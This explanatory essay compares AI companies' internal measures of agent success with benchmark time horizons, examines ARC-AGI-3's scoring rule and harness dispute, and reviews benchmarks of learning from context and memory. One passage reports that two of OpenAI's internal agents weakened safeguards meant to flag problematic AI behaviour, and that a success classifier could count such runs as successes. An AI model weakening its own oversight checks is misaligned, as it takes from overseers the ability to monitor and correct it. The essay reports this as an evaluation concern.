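Naam argues that real work lags behind benchmarks by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. The argument uses figures from OpenAI's November report and the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, all of which are horizons at 80% success.

Naam gives a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours for the best AI on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. A fairer comparison matches each company's figure with the benchmark-based horizon of the same model. It gives ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, which imply benchmark-based horizons of about 6.6 and 6.2 hours. Naam also compares the company figures with the predictions in *AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario, which are 111 and 114 times as high.

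The benchmark-based horizons are indirect estimates, which Naam labels "ECI → METR". They are converted to METR horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. An error in the conversion would affect both ratios. The 26.7-hour figure is especially doubtful because METR considered even 50% horizons unreliable above 16 hours on its old tasks.

The estimates of six to seven hours are more plausible. GPT-6 Astra had a 50% horizon of about 40 hours on METR's newer tasks, and 80% horizons have usually been four to six times shorter, which would put its 80% horizon at seven to 10 hours. The conversion is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the gap between benchmarks and company records.

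The 33-fold gap could still come from differences in what the two kinds of figure measure, such as how they count human time. METR times people who are new to a task, whereas OpenAI's September report refers only to the time "a human would take". If OpenAI's estimates assume one of its own researchers, who already knows the code, they will be much shorter than METR's times for the same work. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. Multiplying OpenAI's 12 minutes by that ratio would give one to 3.6 hours and reduce the gap to between about twofold and sevenfold.

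That adjustment makes the benchmark look more accurate, but it doesn't make the agents more useful to OpenAI, where an agent saves the time of employees who already know the code. A manager who reads that an agent has a seven-hour horizon and gives it seven hours of an experienced employee's work will usually be disappointed. Naam is right on this practical point, even if his ratios overstate the difference in ability.

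### Why 80% is a difficult level to compare

Agents at OpenAI failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so their 80% horizon must be much shorter than two hours. Fitting METR's logistic curve to the two groups of tasks in the November results can show how sensitive the horizon is. The fit treats the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the midpoints of the two groups on a logarithmic scale.

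In October, the odds of success were 0.46/0.54, or 0.85, for the shorter group and 0.35/0.65, or 0.54, for the longer one. The natural logarithm of 0.85/0.54 gives a slope b of about 0.46 per doubling of task length. The same calculation for March gives a slope of 0.69. The resulting horizons are:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

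October's 80% horizon is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratios. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, but close to the seven months METR originally found. The 80% horizon, however, hardly grew, which is consistent with Naam's argument that real work is falling further behind the forecasts.

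The second row is much less reliable than the first. With rounding to whole percentages alone, March's 80% horizon could be anywhere from nine to 17 minutes and October's from 13 to 21, so it could have more than doubled or become shorter. The 50% horizon at least doubled, whatever the unrounded percentages were. Success rates on tasks of 10 to 30 minutes would give a much better estimate of the 80% horizon because they would require less extrapolation.

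Impossible tasks also lower the measured horizon, an objection from critics that Naam addresses. A request may fail because the agent lacks permission to open a file, or because the researcher loses interest halfway through. If 15% of requests fail for such reasons, whatever their length, an agent must succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Adjusting the October figures for this raises the agent's 80% horizon on the remaining tasks from 16 minutes to 33. If more than 20% of requests were impossible, no agent could reach 80% at any length.

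Some of these failures still count against the agents, because a good human colleague would ask for the missing permission, and dealing with such obstacles is part of real work. But a measure shouldn't be used to calculate how fast agents are improving if even the most capable agent can't score above 80% on it. Naam therefore has considerably stronger evidence that agents are unreliable at OpenAI than that they are improving slowly.

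### When help counts as failure

In the November success rates, every intervention also counts as a failure, whether the researcher had to take over the job or only wrote "use the other data set". In the second case, an agent might save her five hours and need only ten seconds of her attention.

October's 35% success rate without help on four-to-eight-hour tasks would correspond to about 70% with help if people still stepped in during half of the successful tasks, as they had in the months before the September report. This is only a rough illustration, because OpenAI has since changed its method and newer agents may need less steering.

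METR's agents also work without help, but they start with exact instructions. A researcher can send a vague request because she expects to correct the agent later. Some of her interventions therefore supply information that a benchmark's instructions would have included from the start. Others may be new requests she makes because the first result gave her a better idea.

For a manager, a more useful measure is the human time saved, minus the time people spend writing requests, checking results and correcting mistakes. If a task would take a person six hours, the request and checking take 20 minutes, and one attempt in three succeeds, delegation saves an average of one hour and 40 minutes per task, provided failures are easy to spot and do no damage. If the request and checking take three hours because good results are hard to tell from bad ones, delegation loses an average of one hour per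 task.

### What only real use can reveal

A staged test can measure success more cleanly than these logs, but it can't show how people adapt their work to agents or which jobs they are willing to hand over.

OpenAI used a scheme developed by Epoch AI to sort its agents' output into six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Use grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny share of the total. Researchers mostly did that part themselves. The small share could reflect the agents' poor judgment, the researchers' habits or the fact that a plan takes fewer words than a program, so it doesn't show how often agents succeed at planning.

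Changes elsewhere at OpenAI are harder to dismiss. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts to a main technical support channel also declined, and OpenAI found no sign that the questions had moved to another channel run by people. This drop in requests for help, which benchmarks can't measure, suggests that agents can solve at least some problems that depend on private knowledge of the company's systems.

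In the November interviews, according to The Rundown AI, researchers still criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said Codex had helped generate key insights for the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra. It would be hard to capture a contribution like that in a staged test, because nobody knows in advance which idea a future model will need. However, the accounts depend on memory, and after a long exchange with an agent it can be hard to say who had an idea first.

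Newman's list of signs from 2025 included users who find long jobs worth paying and waiting for. The growing use of agents by OpenAI's researchers is limited evidence of this, because the researchers don't pay the bills themselves. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of agents a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. By October, the figure was $2,400, and at the 90th percentile it was $23,000. OpenAI warned, according to EconoTimes, that the increase may come partly from more expensive models and changes to the software around them.

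In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to frontier agents. The question was hypothetical, and nobody had to work with the smaller team. Still, the answers show that researchers value the agents highly despite success rates below 50% on tasks of a few hours.

### What outsiders would need to check

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that the whole process of AI research has not sped up significantly, and that people remain involved even as parts of it become automated. This fits with an internal 80% horizon of only nine minutes. OpenAI's similar result makes it less likely that one company's unusual projects explain the finding, though the same selection effects could bias both sets of figures.

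Anthropic instead measures how much of its AI research and development work its models lead. That share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. Claude counts as leading a task if it does most of the work from a broad request under human supervision, even if a person helps. Anthropic also weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Its 26% and OpenAI's 46% therefore can't be used to compare the companies' agents.

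Companies could make their figures much more informative without publishing the logs, which contain trade secrets. If they reported success separately for each kind of task, along with the share of tasks of each kind, outsiders could calculate what the overall rate would have been with an unchanged mix:

adjusted success rate = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here each w is a task type's share of the work in the starting month, and each s is the agents' current success rate on that type. This calculation gives 62% instead of 42% in the example of routine and hard tasks. It works only if the types are narrow enough that the tasks within them don't also get harder.

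Outsiders would also need to know how many tasks the classifier left out as uncertain, how often people intervened, and how often an expert who read the same session disagreed with the classifier. The experts should estimate how long the task would take a person before they see how the agent did, because a task can look harder once an agent has failed at it. They should also check whether the agent broke any rules. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, and a classifier that checks only whether the job got done could count such a run as a success.

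An independent evaluator with access to the logs could do these checks without revealing the company's research. METR had some such access for its November assessment of Anthropic. It found that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so readers can't judge that explanation. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and credits OpenAI with setting the standard for openness. OpenAI has proposed that AI companies publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up their research. Outsiders won't be able to compare these indicators across companies unless the companies also agree on what counts as a task, a success and an intervention.

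## How can the speed of learning in an unfamiliar setting be measured?

A company's records can show that an agent repaired a training script, but not whether it worked out how the script functions or had already seen thousands like it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce skill by building knowledge of the task into a system, or by giving it so much training data that almost nothing it encounters later is new. A program can become the best Go player in the world this way and still be unable to play draughts.

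Chollet proposed measuring skill-acquisition efficiency instead. In a very simplified form, for a task on which the system reaches the required skill,

efficiency = difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

The difficulty of generalising is how far the test situations differ from the ones the system practised on. Suppose two people reach the same skill with a firm's invoicing software after one day of practice each. One had used an earlier version for years, and the other had never sent an invoice. The second person learned much more efficiently.

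Chollet defined these quantities using the lengths of the shortest computer programs that would do certain jobs, and nobody can calculate such lengths in general. The formula is therefore more useful for designing a test than for scoring one. A designer can pick tasks for which everybody has about the same prior knowledge, allow very little practice, and use test items unlike anything the system has seen.

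### From puzzles to games

Chollet published his own test, now called ARC-AGI-1, with the paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule, such as filling in every closed shape, turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Solving the puzzles requires only what psychologists call core knowledge, which nearly all people share and which includes some basic geometry and the idea that objects persist.

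*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, recounts the history of these puzzles. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of them by trying combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did badly until late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, which reason before they answer, made the first real progress. In March 2025 the Foundation released the harder ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles take people about five minutes each, compared with 30 seconds for the originals.

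*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. A year later, four teams passed 85%. The best system, by Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% on the private puzzles, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), so ARC-AGI-2 is close to saturation too.

High scores on these puzzles no longer show efficient learning, because developers can also produce this skill through extensive training. They can have a model generate similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, millions of times. The Foundation believes something like this has happened with the leading models, perhaps unintentionally. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC, yet the model's reasoning referred to the numbers by the colours that ARC puzzles give them. In the 2026 competition,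 a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. A model that small has very little general knowledge, so its score is better evidence of targeted training than of general intelligence.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the actions may include five keys, an undo key and clicking on a cell. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help. A model is told which actions are available and how to reply, but the only explanation of the game it gets is "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

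The player therefore has to discover both what each action does and what the goal is. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes an early version of one game, ls20. In the first level, the player moves with the arrow keys and has to find an object that changes the shape of a key until it opens the exit. The second level adds items that replenish a limited supply of moves, and the third adds a colour that the key must have. By the last level, the player can see only part of the grid. New players are told none of this, and the only sign of success is that the next level begins.

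The Foundation set up a small game studio to design games without letters, numbers or cultural symbols such as green for "go". Each game's first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The studio also compared the games with each other, and judged two too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half the combined length of two separate solutions.

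Early models often noticed what an action did but couldn't use that knowledge. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 replays and records of the models' reasoning. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 learned by its fourth move that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two actions to reproduce the pattern it needed. GPT-5.5 mistook the game ls20 for the arcade game Breakout and wasted moves as a result.

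A model could also pass a level without understanding it. In a third game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves on the false assumption that clicking teleported its character. The second level required matching and pushing shapes, but the model kept that assumption and never recovered. The number of levels passed can therefore overstate what a model has learned, especially when it passes only the first.

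### The human baseline and the hidden games

More than 450 members of the public tried the games at a test centre in San Francisco. They had one attempt at each unfamiliar game, which typically took about seven minutes. The Foundation paid participants $115–140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. It kept a game only if at least two of about ten people completed all of its levels.

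The Foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means only that each game passed this test, not that a typical person can solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 plays of the public games, and 145 of them (42%) reached the end. All ten people who played the easiest game solved it, but only two of 14 solved the hardest.

Of the 135 games, 25 are public, and they are easier than the rest. Another 55 form the semi-private set, which the Foundation uses to test commercial models over the internet. The last 55 are fully private and reserved for the competition. The private games use different mechanics from the public ones, so practising on the public set should help less. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the official leaderboard with the same kind of set-up, so results from different sets shouldn't be compared directly.

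### Relative human action efficiency

The scoring rule, called relative human action efficiency (RHAE), compares the number of moves an agent makes with the number a person needs. If the human baseline for a level is h moves and the agent takes a moves, its score for the level is

S = (h / a)²

An agent that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The Foundation squares the ratio of baseline moves to agent moves because a score of 50% for using twice as many moves seemed too generous. A level the agent doesn't complete scores zero.

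Later levels count for more. In a game with n levels, the score is

game score = (1×S₁ + 2×S₂ + … + n×Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

Suppose an agent playing a three-level game uses twice as many moves as the human on level 1, matches the human on level 2 and fails level 3. Its score for the game is (1 × 0.25 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0) / 6, or 37.5%. The overall result is the average score across all games.

Several versions of the rule still circulate. At launch, the baseline was the second-best person on each level, and no level could score more than 100%. The current rule dates from 14 April 2026, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) listed no later change to the scoring as of late November. The baseline is now the median person who completed the level, or the slower of the middle two if an even number of people completed it. A level can score up to 115%, but the score for a whole game can't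 exceed the weighted share of levels completed. An agent that finishes four out of five levels can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%.

The Foundation made the change partly because the old baseline could depend on luck. In at least one level, an early choice could rule out the shortest solution before the player had any way of knowing. If the second-best person happened to choose well, everyone else looked inefficient. The Foundation estimates that the new rule raised AI scores by only about half a percentage point, but those scores were then close to zero. The baseline matters much more for a stronger agent. If the second-best person takes 40 moves and the median person takes 60, an agent that takes 80 scores 25% under the old rule and 56% under the new one.

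ARC Prize's documentation caps a level's score at 1.15, but the equation in the technical report caps h/a at 1.15 before squaring it, which allows a score of 1.32. The report's text also gives 115%, so the equation is probably wrong. Under either version, extra credit on some levels can make up for a weak one. With scores capped at 1.15, an agent with the maximum score on the first four levels of a five-level game could use about 20% more moves than the baseline on the last level and still get 100%. A perfect score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an agent matched the median person on every level, although ARC Prize describes it that way.

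To save money, the Foundation also stops an agent that has used five times the baseline number of moves on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, since the agent could then earn at most 4% for that level. But players have to complete the levels in order. If stopping ends the game, as the wording suggests, a slow learner that needs six times the baseline on level 2 also cannot attempt the later levels, which carry most of the marks.

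### From below 1% to nearly 100%

At launch, the best of the four leading models scored 0.5%. Karten, in *Continual Harness*, puts the best verified score on 30 June at only 1.5%. Scores then rose very quickly:

| Model | Reported | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | launch | 0.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
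| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

The two columns result from a dispute in July. OpenAI investigated why models were scoring far below what their other abilities suggested. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a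 sixth as much text.

Chollet largely accepted the point. He ruled out software designed for the benchmark, but not general settings available to every customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He also acknowledged that different settings for different companies make comparisons less fair, and asked for clear reporting of settings and costs. The Foundation now has two set-ups. The Standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses a company's own features for preserving the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations.

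The adapter better measures how fast a deployed system can learn, because remembering why you tried something is part of learning. A person who forgot her reasoning after every move would probably play badly too. The Standard harness is more useful for comparing models on equal terms, but its scores depend heavily on how well a model writes notes to itself.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra played very differently from the models of the spring. Astra wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning moves. It used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. This figure must come from the adapter runs, because it is incompatible with a score of 62.7%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, so 100% is well above an ordinary person's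 score.

With the adapter, ARC-AGI-3 became saturated about six months after launch. Its capped scores can't show how much faster than people the best models learn, although the raw move counts could. The Foundation also estimates the fewest moves that someone who already understood a game would need. Subtracting this from the moves a new player makes gives a rough count of the moves used for learning. If an expert needs 20 moves, a typical beginner 50 and an agent 35, the agent used 15 moves for learning, half the beginner's 30. RHAE would hide the size of this difference because it would cap the agent's score.

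### Systems built for the games

Scores from purpose-built systems need separate treatment because they also reflect how well people prepared the system. Rudakov and colleagues' graph search, for example, doesn't learn in the usual sense. It divides each frame into single-coloured patches and ranks them by how likely they are to be buttons. It then maps every state it has seen and every action it has tried in each, and always heads for the nearest untried action, starting with the most promising ones.

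In a preview with six games, this method solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels over five runs. With a limit of 4,000 moves per game, it solved 19. Under the same limit, a system based on GPT-4.1 solved five levels in the three private games, one fewer than random play. In the official run, a bug made the graph search repeat moves that reset the game. It solved only 12 private levels but still finished third.

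The preview counted levels solved, used the number of moves only to break ties, and allowed up to 96,000 moves per game. Under the current rule, a thorough search scores very little. If a person needs 50 moves for a level and a search needs 1,000, the search scores 0.25% on that level, and the Foundation would stop an official run after 250 moves. RHAE is a clear improvement here, since a system that tries everything hasn't learned much from each move.

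Newer systems use program induction, in which the system guesses a rule, writes it as a program and tests whether the program fits what it has seen. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to the 2026 competition that was built on an open model and had no internet access. On ARC-AGI-2, separate agents write and test programs that turn one grid into the other. In the games, each agent tries a short series of moves to test an idea, then saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files that remain after the model's input has filled up. The developers didn't train the model on the test games, so everything it learns about a game is in its input or in the files.

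Frieder's best entry scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard, using one graphics card for nine hours. The winner of the competition, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. In June its leading entry was a small open model that played by writing and running Python code, according to ARC Prize. These results can't be ranked against the verified scores for commercial models, which come from different games. They do show that a well-designed system can learn a lot with a fairly modest model.

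ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* also lists ARC-AGI-3 systems that outside teams tested on the public games. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from about 30% to 100% with an elaborate agent system. But a perfect score on the public set alone proves little, because the Foundation has released a program that also scores 100% by replaying human moves.

The Foundation has better evidence that a system can be fitted too closely to the games its designers know. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around three public games, and the Foundation tried it on others. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0% on another game. Alexis Fox, a member of the Duke team, and co-authors have since won first place in the 2026 paper competition for a more general system, which lets a model use code to search a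 complete record of its own play.

### Counting moves but not computation

RHAE doesn't count how much a model thinks between moves. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* pointed out at launch that only actions in the game count, and that long chains of reasoning don't lower the score. A model could consider thousands of possible moves and be rated as efficient as a person who considered three, if both took the same number of actions.

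The Foundation says it deliberately chose moves as its only measure because they can be counted in the same way for people and machines, and fewer moves also mean less data and less exposure to risk. It reports the cost of each run next to the score. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The human testers averaged about nine games per session, so each game cost around $15 plus the $5 bonus.

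The score is still meaningful despite that large difference, because Chollet's definition is about how much experience a learner needs, and thinking doesn't count as experience. If every attempt annoys a customer or damages equipment, an agent that learns from few attempts is valuable even when each one takes a lot of computation. More thinking can also be cheaper overall. With the Standard harness, Astra's run at maximum reasoning effort scored 62.7% and cost about $26,000, while its medium-effort run scored 38.6% and cost $48,000. The medium-effort run cost more because its weaker play needed many more moves.

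### Poor eyesight or slow learning?

People see the games on a screen, but models receive each frame as text representing 4,096 cells. A low score might therefore reflect trouble recognising shapes. Rudakov and colleagues found that perception can matter a lot. Random play solved three levels in the public preview games. When the program first divided the frame into patches and clicked on objects instead of arbitrary cells, it solved five levels of one game and two of another.

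In reply, the Foundation points to the Duke result. Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game without any change to the format of the frames, so it must have been able to read them. Poor perception could still explain the other game, where the score stayed at zero. The recent near-perfect scores are stronger evidence, since they show that the best models can read the frames well enough. Perception is now a more plausible explanation for low scores from weak models than from strong ones.

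### One narrow talent?

A system might also be good at learning grid games and little else. The games have no language, colleagues or deadlines, and they always have a winning state. The Foundation deliberately removed cultural knowledge to isolate abstract reasoning. It argues that agents at work face the same demands when they use an unfamiliar website or internal tool, because they have to form a theory, test it, and apply what they learn to the next problem.

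This is plausible, but the Foundation hasn't shown that ARC-AGI-3 scores predict how quickly an agent learns a real job. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have the highest scores in the table, yet neither met Epoch AI's standard on real tasks from its staff. Those tasks need much more than fast learning, so the result doesn't refute the Foundation's argument. But it does mean that a high score doesn't guarantee an agent will do well as a newcomer in an office, where much of the learning comes from documents and workplace experience.

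### Training on similar games

Developers could train a model on thousands of games that imitate those in the test, as the Foundation suspects they did with the earlier puzzles. The model would then look like a fast learner because it already knew how such games tend to work. In Chollet's terms, the model would have gained prior knowledge, and its score would not have been adjusted for it.

The Foundation's defences include keeping most games private, making them unlike the public ones, and leaving public results off its official leaderboard. The Foundation also aims to report results only for systems that nobody has specially prepared for ARC-AGI-3, but it can't inspect a company's training data, so this depends partly on trust. The semi-private games also pass through the companies' servers during testing, and the Foundation acknowledges a small risk that they will leak.

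The rise from 1.5% to 30.2% within about a month could reflect a real advance in learning, training on similar games, or both, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which. Better memory settings explain OpenAI's gain in July but not Claude Opus 5's, which was measured on the official harness. A stronger test would use games of a completely different kind, made after the model was trained. OpenAI mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. But the game is a sequel, so the model could already have known a great deal about how to play it.

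New games are slow and expensive to make because each needs designers and about ten human testers. The Foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, but Faisal reports that it will focus on inventing new ideas. If so, it may not replace ARC-AGI-3 as a test of how quickly a system learns the rules of an unfamiliar setting.

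## How quickly do AI systems absorb new facts and working skills?

ARC-AGI-3 measures how few moves a system needs to work out a short game. A newcomer in an office has to learn from manuals, colleagues and mistakes, and what they learn should still be useful months later. In the marketing campaign, for example, someone might mention once that the legal team checks every price claim, and the newcomer should remember that when writing every later slogan.

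A deployed AI system can take in a fact like this in three ways. Someone can put it in the model's input, the system can write it in notes that it reads later, or the developer can train the model further. Training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds.

| | What is stored | How long it lasts | What "quickly" could count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The text itself, such as a manual or the conversation so far | Until the session ends or the text no longer fits | Examples or tokens the model needs before it gets something right |
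| Notes | Whatever the system wrote down or saved from earlier sessions | Until someone deletes it, though it may go out of date | Tasks or hours of experience before results improve |
| Weights | No separate record, only small changes throughout the model | Until later training overwrites it | Times the model must see a fact in training, and the cost of that training |

The fastest way to give a model new information is to put it in the input, because a model can read a long manual in a minute or so. But it has to read the manual again in every new session, and the company pays each time. Training the model on the information is slower and more expensive, but afterwards the model can use it without looking it up.

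### Learning from material in the input

An early test of this kind, *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer et al., 2023), gave models a grammar, a word list and example sentences in Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. Translations into English were scored by their overlap with a reference translation. The best model scored 44.7, and a person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6. These models are long out of date, but the design is good because a model that has hardly seen any Kalamang must get nearly all its knowledge of the language from the book.

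*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to many kinds of professional material. Experts wrote 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. To make sure models didn't already know the material, the experts invented some of it, such as the legal system of a fictional country, altered real facts, and used very new or obscure documents. Without the material, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

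One context is the manual for a drone delivery system. A user wants to send dangerous goods in gusty wind and tells the model to use a nonexistent command to skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro identified the command as missing from the manual and refused to use it. But the safe plan it offered instead left out the required airspace request, along with the drone and destination the user had named.

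GPT-5.1 solved 23.7% of the tasks, the most of the ten models, and the average was 17.2%. The newer GPT-5.2 solved only 18.1%. Models did worst when they had to discover a rule from data instead of applying one stated in the material.

The models were probably closer to success than these scores suggest. A task counts as solved only if the answer meets every criterion, of which there are 16.6 on average. If GPT-5.1 had the same independent chance of meeting each one, its score of 23.7% would mean that it met about 92% of them. Raising that to 96% would lift its score to about 51%. Some criteria concern format, and about 35% of GPT-5.1's failures included a formatting error. But it ignored something in the material in 55% of its failures and misapplied the material in 62% (a failure can have several causes), so its main difficulty was using the new knowledge.

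Methods for helping models use the material they are given have improved results only a little so far. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that twelve existing methods brought limited gains over giving the model the full text. *ContextGuard* (2026), which has a model audit its own answer, raised the score of the small model Qwen3.5-9B from 10.4% to 15.8%.

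Much of what a newcomer learns from is messier than a company manual. *CL-bench Life* (2026) tests AI systems on everyday material. Its 405 tasks draw on conversations, fragmented notes and records of people's activities, according to Epoch AI's page on the test. One task is to find the largest recurring waste of money in four months of bank statements. Systems again score close to zero when they aren't given the material.

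Neither test measures speed, because the model gets all the material at once. CL-bench also has no human baseline. Dou and colleagues point out that the experts who wrote the material would be biased subjects, and other people may lack the background to follow it. They suggest giving novices in each field a fixed time to study, which would also show how much a person learns in that time.

### How to read a learning curve

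Researchers can measure how quickly a system learns by giving it a series of related tasks and plotting its success rate at each position in the series. For example, one system might succeed 70% of the time on every task, while another starts at 40% and improves steadily to 80% by the twentieth.

The improving system's success rate passes the steady system's at task 16. Over all twenty tasks, the improving system completes 12 on average, compared with 14 for the steady one, so it would rank lower on a benchmark that reported only the average. If its success rate then stays at 80%, its total catches up after 40 tasks and then pulls ahead. A company with hundreds of similar jobs should choose the improving system. But if that system loses its memory after every ten tasks, its success rate never rises above 59%, and the company should choose the steady one.

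A rising curve isn't proof of learning, because the later tasks may simply be easier. The best check is to run the same system on the same tasks with its memory wiped before each one. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, build their main measure on this comparison:

gain = (score with memory − score without memory) / (maximum score − score without memory)

If the improving system averages 60% with its memory and 40% without it, its gain is 20/60, or 33%. If it also averages 60% without memory, its gain is zero and the curve rose only because the tasks got easier. If the steady system scores 70% both with and without memory, its gain is also zero.

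### Seven problems in a row

Dou, Zhang and colleagues' *EvaLearn* (2025), an earlier benchmark from some of the team behind CL-bench, arranges 648 problems in 182 sequences of seven. A sequence might consist of sliding-tile puzzles with different sizes and symbols. Before each new problem, the model sees the earlier ones, its own answers and a judge's feedback on them. The researchers report overall accuracy, accuracy after the first few problems, how soon the model first succeeds, and its longest run of successes. They also fit a straight line to accuracy at each position in the sequence, and use its slope to measure how fast the model improves.

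Five of the nine models did better this way than when they solved each problem separately, although GPT-4o gained only 0.1 percentage points. OpenAI's o3-mini improved most, from 54.3% to 64.8%, while DeepSeek-R1 fell from 55.7% to 46.4%. The extra text may have distracted R1, much as models do worse when they get their instructions over several messages. Initial scores were a poor guide to how well a model would learn, since R1 and o3-mini started at almost the same level.

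Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the steepest overall slope, 2.08 percentage points per problem, or about 12 points from the first problem to the seventh. The improvement is probably real, because with 182 sequences, chance would typically shift a slope like this by only about 0.7 points. The slopes for single problem types are much less certain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning version had a slope of 1.89 on sequential reasoning, but chance could easily explain it because there were only 17 such sequences.

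All nine models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence of how current systems perform. Seven problems are also far fewer than an employee meets in a month. The benchmark is still useful as evidence that a model's ability and its rate of improvement can differ.

### Is it better to keep notes or everything?

To help agents use longer experience, developers often add a memory system that saves selected facts and retrieves them later. *Momento* (2026) points out that many tests of these systems measure only whether the agent can recall a fact from a long conversation. According to *MemoryArena* (2026), memory systems now score close to the maximum on such tests, but it is unclear whether this recall helps agents to act. For example, an agent might recall what the sales director said in March when asked, but fail to use it when writing a slogan in May.

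Asawa and colleagues instead test whether an agent's work improves with experience. In one of their six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The table and column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for some products and in dollars for others. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of those queries it doesn't use. If it remembers how the database is organised, it needs fewer queries. Halfway through, the database changes, so the agent also has to notice that some of its knowledge is out of date.

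The table shows the average gain over all six tasks for two models with different kinds of memory:

| Model | What it keeps | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4% (±3.6) | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, which condenses long histories | 23.9% (±5.7) | $39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Its own notes | 18.2% (±3.4) | $32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% (±9.1) | $18 |
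| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, which retrieves saved facts | 20.2% (±5.9) | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE, which maintains a "playbook" | 8.6% (±2.5) | $63 |
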